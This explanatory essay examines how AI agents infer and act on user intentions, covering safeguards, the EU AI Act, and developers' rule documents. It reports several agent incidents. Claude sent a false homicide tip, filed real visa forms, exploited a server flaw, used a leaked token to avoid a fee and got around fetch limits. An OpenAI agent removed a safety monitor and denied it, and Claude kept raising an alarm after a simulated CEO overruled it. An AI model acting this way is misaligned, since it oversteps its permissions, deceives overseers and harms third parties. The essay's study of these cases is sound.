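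The scan reader does not need to understand the individual patient, because the people running the programme have already decided how to act on the reader's scores. A hospital should therefore mainly test the reader's accuracy on scans like the hospital's own, and occasionally check that this way of using the scores still suits the patients.

The main risk with the trading system lies in what its designers left out. Suppose a client wants to keep some shares until a shareholders' vote, but nobody has entered this as a limit. The system may sell the shares the day before the vote at an excellent price. Better price forecasts would not prevent this and might make the sale more likely.

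A personal agent has the hardest job of the three. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). They can also do so without being asked. An agent that waits for a request has at least a few words to interpret, but one that acts unprompted has to infer whether the user wants anything done at all.

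### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several things its Claude models did on other people's websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police.

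According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Its instructions forbade it to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give personal data or make destructive submissions, but not to fill in and send forms.

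Anthropic says Claude was probably just producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though further analysis might change its view. If that is right, Claude seems to have followed the list of forbidden actions item by item and failed to work out, or to consider, what the list was for. Everything on it could affect real people or their property, and a human temp given the same list would hardly have thought a false murder tip was acceptable because nobody had mentioned forms.

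Claude's false tip did little harm. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police still objected that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". None of these people had given Claude an instruction, so an agent that considered only its user's intentions would have overlooked them.

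In another case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after practice environments failed to load, according to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026). One was submitted in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), and the department had processed none of them when the problem came to light.

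The agent may have failed to recognise that the site was real. If so, it could have understood what the testers wanted and still filed a real application. But if it knew the site was real and submitted the form to finish the task, better recognition would not have helped. The number of applications doesn't distinguish these explanations, because the agent could have repeated either mistake whenever the practice site failed.

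The remaining cases look less like misunderstandings. Bot Mutiny describes what Claude Mythos Preview did when it couldn't reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis. A script on the university's server would send back any file on request. The model used the script to get the script's own code, found a flaw in it, and exploited the flaw to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5, working on a researcher's statistics project, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Other models used link-shortening services to get around limits in their tool for fetching web pages.

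Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. In these cases Claude had apparently understood the task, since the researcher wanted the statistics and Claude obtained data for them. But Bratman argued that people's intentions belong to larger plans, and a researcher's plans presumably include not breaking into a university or taking data without paying. Claude pursued the statistics at the expense of the rest of the plan.

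It is harder to tell whether Claude knew this. Finding and exploiting the flaw took several steps, so it was not a slip, but a model could treat each step as ordinary troubleshooting. The fee is better evidence, because an agency that charges for data has stated its terms about as clearly as a website can, and an agent that noticed the fee and bypassed it would have known what the owner wanted. A limit in a fetching tool is more ambiguous because it may be a rule or a technical fault.

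These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it had reviewed, or the share of runs affected. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considered them much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

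### Precautions and their costs

The simplest precaution is to limit what an agent can do. A user might let it read email but not send any, or give it a payment card with a limit of $50. Such limits work even if the agent misunderstands everything, so they are the best protection against failures that nobody has thought of. But the agent will often be unable to finish a job, and the user will have to step in or grant more access. Users who get tired of this may give it full access.

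A limit must also be impossible for the agent to get around. The limits on Claude's fetching tool, for example, did not stop Claude from reaching pages through shortened links. An instruction not to spend more than $50 works only if the agent follows it, so a card that declines larger payments is a better limit.

Making actions reversible is easier for the user, since the agent can keep working. It can archive files instead of deleting them, save an email as a draft, or hold it for ten minutes before sending. As in the earlier calculation about deleting a file, the agent can reasonably act with less certainty when an action is easy to undo. But a ten-minute delay is too long if the email accepts an offer that expires in five. Archiving also keeps things the user may have wanted permanently deleted, such as photographs of a former partner. Some actions can't be reversed at all. Philadelphia's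 police could delete the tip, but if a detective had already called the victim's family about it, nobody could have undone the call.

For such actions, the agent can ask for confirmation. The usual rule is to ask when the expected loss from a mistake outweighs the annoyance of a question, but people also pay less attention when they are asked many questions. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, and five of them account for 80% of the harm its mistakes would cause. If it asks about all 100, the user may start approving them without reading and catch only 30% of the mistakes. If it asks only about the five, the user may read carefully and catch 90% of their mistakes, which would prevent 72% of the total harm (0.9 × 0.8) with a twentieth of the interruptions.

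This depends on picking the right five actions. An agent that classifies a police form as a harmless place for example text will not ask before submitting it. Designers can reduce the problem by requiring confirmation for whole categories, such as every form sent to a government website, though the agent will then ask some unnecessary questions.

Agents can also record the assumptions they make. After clearing a desktop, an agent might report, "I assumed that files you opened this month are still in use." The user can correct this in a few seconds, which is much easier than inferring the assumption from a list of 200 moved files. Such a record takes time to read, may contain private information, and may be wrong. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a case from October 2026 in which one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied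 doing so. An automatic log of every action is therefore a useful check on the agent's own account, though it won't contain the agent's assumptions.

Transcripts of an agent's actions are of little use until somebody reads them. The false tip was dated 18 July, but Anthropic only discovered it while reviewing transcripts on 28 September, and told the police in early October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Most users will never review a transcript, so a company that offers agents to millions of people needs automatic ways to find the few that matter.

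Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company now uses to detect when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. When the classifier detects this, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm therefore ends a legitimate task, perhaps hours into the work.

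After the October cases, Anthropic built further tools that, in its own tests, blocked all the cases it had described. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the developers already knew what those cases looked like. Anthropic seems to have recognised this, since it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. However, tests without internet access reveal less about how an agent will behave online. Anthropic also acknowledged that alignment training alone is not enough, at least in the short term.

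### Guessing at bad intentions

Some users would rather the system didn't understand their intentions, and the precautions so far don't account for them. A listener who reasons as Grice described can rely on the speaker wanting to be understood. But someone planning an attack wants an assistant to understand the question without recognising the reason for it, so they may phrase it as a student would.

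Users who mean harm are rare, which makes guessing intent even harder. Suppose 100 of every million requests come from such users, and a classifier detects 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It will flag 95 malicious requests and 9,999 innocent ones. More than 99% of the flagged requests will be innocent, even though the classifier is very accurate by most standards.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI had traditionally trained ChatGPT's models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. This worked well for openly malicious requests but was unreliable when the intent was unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The same question may come from someone preparing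 for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives.

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed the training to focus on what the answer contains, aiming for the most helpful answer that includes nothing unsafe. The model might explain how electrical igniters work and why professionals use them, but leave out figures that would help someone build a bomb.

A general answer can be better than either a full answer or a refusal. Suppose a full answer gives an innocent user 10 units of benefit but does 5,000 units of harm if the user is malicious. A general answer gives the innocent user 6 units of benefit and does only 20 units of harm if the user is malicious. A refusal does neither good nor harm.

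| Response | Expected value if 1 user in 100 is malicious | Expected value if 1 user in 10,000 is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | −40.1 | 9.5 |
| General answer | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The full answer is best when malicious users are very rare, but disastrous when they are more common. The general answer is reasonably good in both cases, so developers can choose it without knowing much about who is asking. The new method mostly removes the need to guess about a particular user, but developers still have to make some guess about users as a whole when they decide how much detail is too much.

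OpenAI reports that the change improved both safety and helpfulness, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses. We would expect this if many of the earlier refusals had gone to innocent people and many of the full answers had contained more than was wise. But an average improvement can still leave some users worse off, such as a licensed firework technician who has a good reason to ask for the exact figure but gets only the general answer. The method may also miss someone who combines several harmless answers into something harmful.

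Developers still have to consider intent, because some information is dangerous only if the person means to do harm with it. A shop's opening hours are safe to tell almost anyone, but not someone who has just written that they plan to attack a member of staff when the shop closes. An assistant that ignored this stated intention because the answer looked harmless would be making a serious mistake.

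### Reading intentions from bodies

Some AI systems are designed to infer what people feel or intend from their faces, voices or movements. The European Union's AI Act regulates these as emotion recognition systems, which Article 3(39) defines as systems "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. Biometric data means personal data, such as an image of someone's face, produced by technical processing of their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

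The Act prohibits AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Read literally, the ban doesn't cover a system that infers only intentions, although such a system still fits the Act's definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission highlights this difference in wording in its guidelines. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that the ban was due to take effect on 2 February 2025, so it has applied for nearly two years.

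The Act's idea of an intention also differs from the philosophers'. *Recital 18*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains the definition and lists "emotions or intentions such as" happiness, anger, shame, satisfaction and amusement. Every item on the full list is an emotion or close to one, and none is a commitment to do something, such as quitting a job. The recital excludes physical states like pain and fatigue, so a system that detects a pilot's tiredness is outside the definition.

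An employer that uses software to infer from workers' voices that someone is angry is probably breaking the law. The wording of the ban is less clear about software that infers only that someone is planning to resign, although a court might still find that the software did so by first inferring dissatisfaction. Someone worried about their job may well find the inference about resigning more intrusive.

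Systems can also have more than one function. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a program that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions or intentions. An employer that buys it for the transcripts needs to find out what else it does. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* says that deployers need safeguards to prevent systems from detecting workers' emotional states.

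Brain signals raise similar questions. Bird & Bird's *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act* mentions neural networks that decode intended movements from EEG recordings. If those recordings count as biometric data, a system that lets a paralysed person move a robotic arm would seem to fit "inferring intentions", though it has nothing to do with emotion. KAIST's method for sensing that an AI system has pursued the wrong goal is a harder case. It is meant to help the system serve the person, but in an office it might amount to detecting whether a worker is satisfied, and the recital lists "satisfaction".

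Most assistants are unaffected, because the words of a typed request aren't biometric data. An assistant can infer from someone's emails that they are furious with their boss without falling under this definition, though other laws on personal data may apply.

The reasons given for the ban concern emotions more than intentions. In *Recital 44*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lawmakers express "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of inferring emotions, since people express them differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person doesn't always express them in the same way. They also warn of discrimination. These objections apply at least as strongly to reading intentions from faces, because a frown is weak evidence that someone is angry and weaker evidence of what they plan to do about it.

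### What companies tell their models

Neither law nor a user's settings can cover every choice an agent makes, so its behaviour depends heavily on the rules that developers give their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 29 October 2026 lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that faithfulness to intent is the foundation and that it means "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

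Faithfulness has limits in this scheme because OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A new part of the document covers evidence about what people want, including earlier conversations and memories. Mowshowitz summarises it as an instruction to use a person's history but not to generalise too far from it or let it override the details of a request. If a user has booked aisle seats for years and now asks for a window seat, the agent should book the window seat.

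The revision also addresses requests that the user may regret, such as OpenAI's example of an angry email. The model can raise considerations that the user has overlooked and help them think again. But according to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a guess about what the user would conclude after more thought does not count as "a decision the user has already made". A personal agent should therefore ask "Are you sure you want to send this tonight?" and send the email if the user says yes, rather than quietly leave it in the drafts folder because the user will probably feel better in the morning.

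Another new rule might have prevented the false tip. Under it, OpenAI's models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task appears to be a simulation or test. Mowshowitz reasonably asks why the rule covers only side effects, since direct effects can be just as real. He also regrets that users can now override a separate rule about controlling and communicating side effects.

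Mowshowitz describes the *Model Spec* as a set of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and virtue. Under the constitution published in January 2026, Claude should consider what a person immediately wants, the deeper goal behind the request, and the unstated standards an answer should meet, and should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, a user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but need not fix them.

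Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This fits the company's broader aims in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which calls for AI that is "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits" instead of an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy.

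For most everyday requests, these rules would probably lead to similar behaviour. A model following either OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules could express a concern about sending the angry email and would then respect the user's choice. The rules differ most clearly when a restriction prevents the agent from finishing its task. Microsoft's draft has the plainest rule, which is to stop and fail. OpenAI's revision also bars models from getting around prohibitions indirectly or by delegating. The constitution leaves more to Claude's judgement, which should help in situations that no rule anticipated and hurt when the judgement is poor.

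The rules are a better guide to what a company wants than to what its models do. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the *Model Spec*, and Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. Claude worked around restrictions although nothing in its constitution told it to break into servers. Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples in the *Model Spec* teach a model little about cases where principles conflict, because several principles already support the answers.

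### Acting on the intention or keeping to the instruction

The best argument for acting on an inferred intention is that instructions are nearly always incomplete. "Delete the files on my desktop that are more than a year old" could cover a thesis that the user began over a year ago and edited yesterday, which the user would want to keep. Listing every exception might take longer than clearing the desktop, and the list would still be incomplete. When Anthropic's testers wrote a list of forbidden actions, they did not think of police forms. As agents take on longer tasks, they will meet more situations that nobody foresaw.

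One reason to keep to the instruction is that users are entitled to make decisions about their own files and emails, including foolish ones. OpenAI makes the related point about society that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Instructions are also easier to check than intentions. The user can see whether an agent deleted the files it was told to delete, but may find it hard to dispute a claim about what they really wanted.

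Misjudging intentions matters more at scale. A human assistant who misjudges what people want when they ask for a tidy desktop lets down a few clients, but a model with ten million users that misjudges 1% of them in the same way fails 100,000 people. Users with unusual habits will probably suffer most.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a scenario, constructed by Anthropic's researchers, in which the company was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm. A simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence, rejected Claude's concerns and told it to stop. Claude continued to raise the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle.

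Even if Anthropic's deeper intention was to release only safe models, Claude was no longer filling a gap in its instructions, because the chief executive had considered that concern and made a decision. Its conduct may be morally defensible, as a human whistleblower's sometimes is, but that would not mean it did what its instructor intended. The Bureau notes that such scenarios are deliberately constructed, which raises questions about what they prove.

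The October cases are a more practical warning. Claude inferred the researcher's goal well, but pursued it past a restriction that should have stopped it. An agent that gave less weight to the goal and more to the limits of its instructions would have reported that the data required a payment. A defender of inferred intent could reasonably argue that Claude inferred too little, since it neglected what the researcher would have thought of its methods. But following a simple rule to stop would have demanded less of the agent than inferring several people's intentions correctly and weighing them well.

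These arguments support treating an inferred intention as usually a good reason for an agent to do less than the instruction allows, but a much weaker reason to do more. If the agent spares the thesis, the user can still delete it later. An agent that infers that its user would love a holiday in Lisbon should suggest it and let the user book, even if the inference is right. When the agent needs to go beyond the instruction or past a restriction, it should ask.

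However, doing less is not always safe. If a user tells an agent to cancel a subscription before it renews at midnight and the agent holds back because the user might regret it, the user will pay for another year. An agent that departs from an instruction should therefore tell the user at once, while the user can still overrule the decision.
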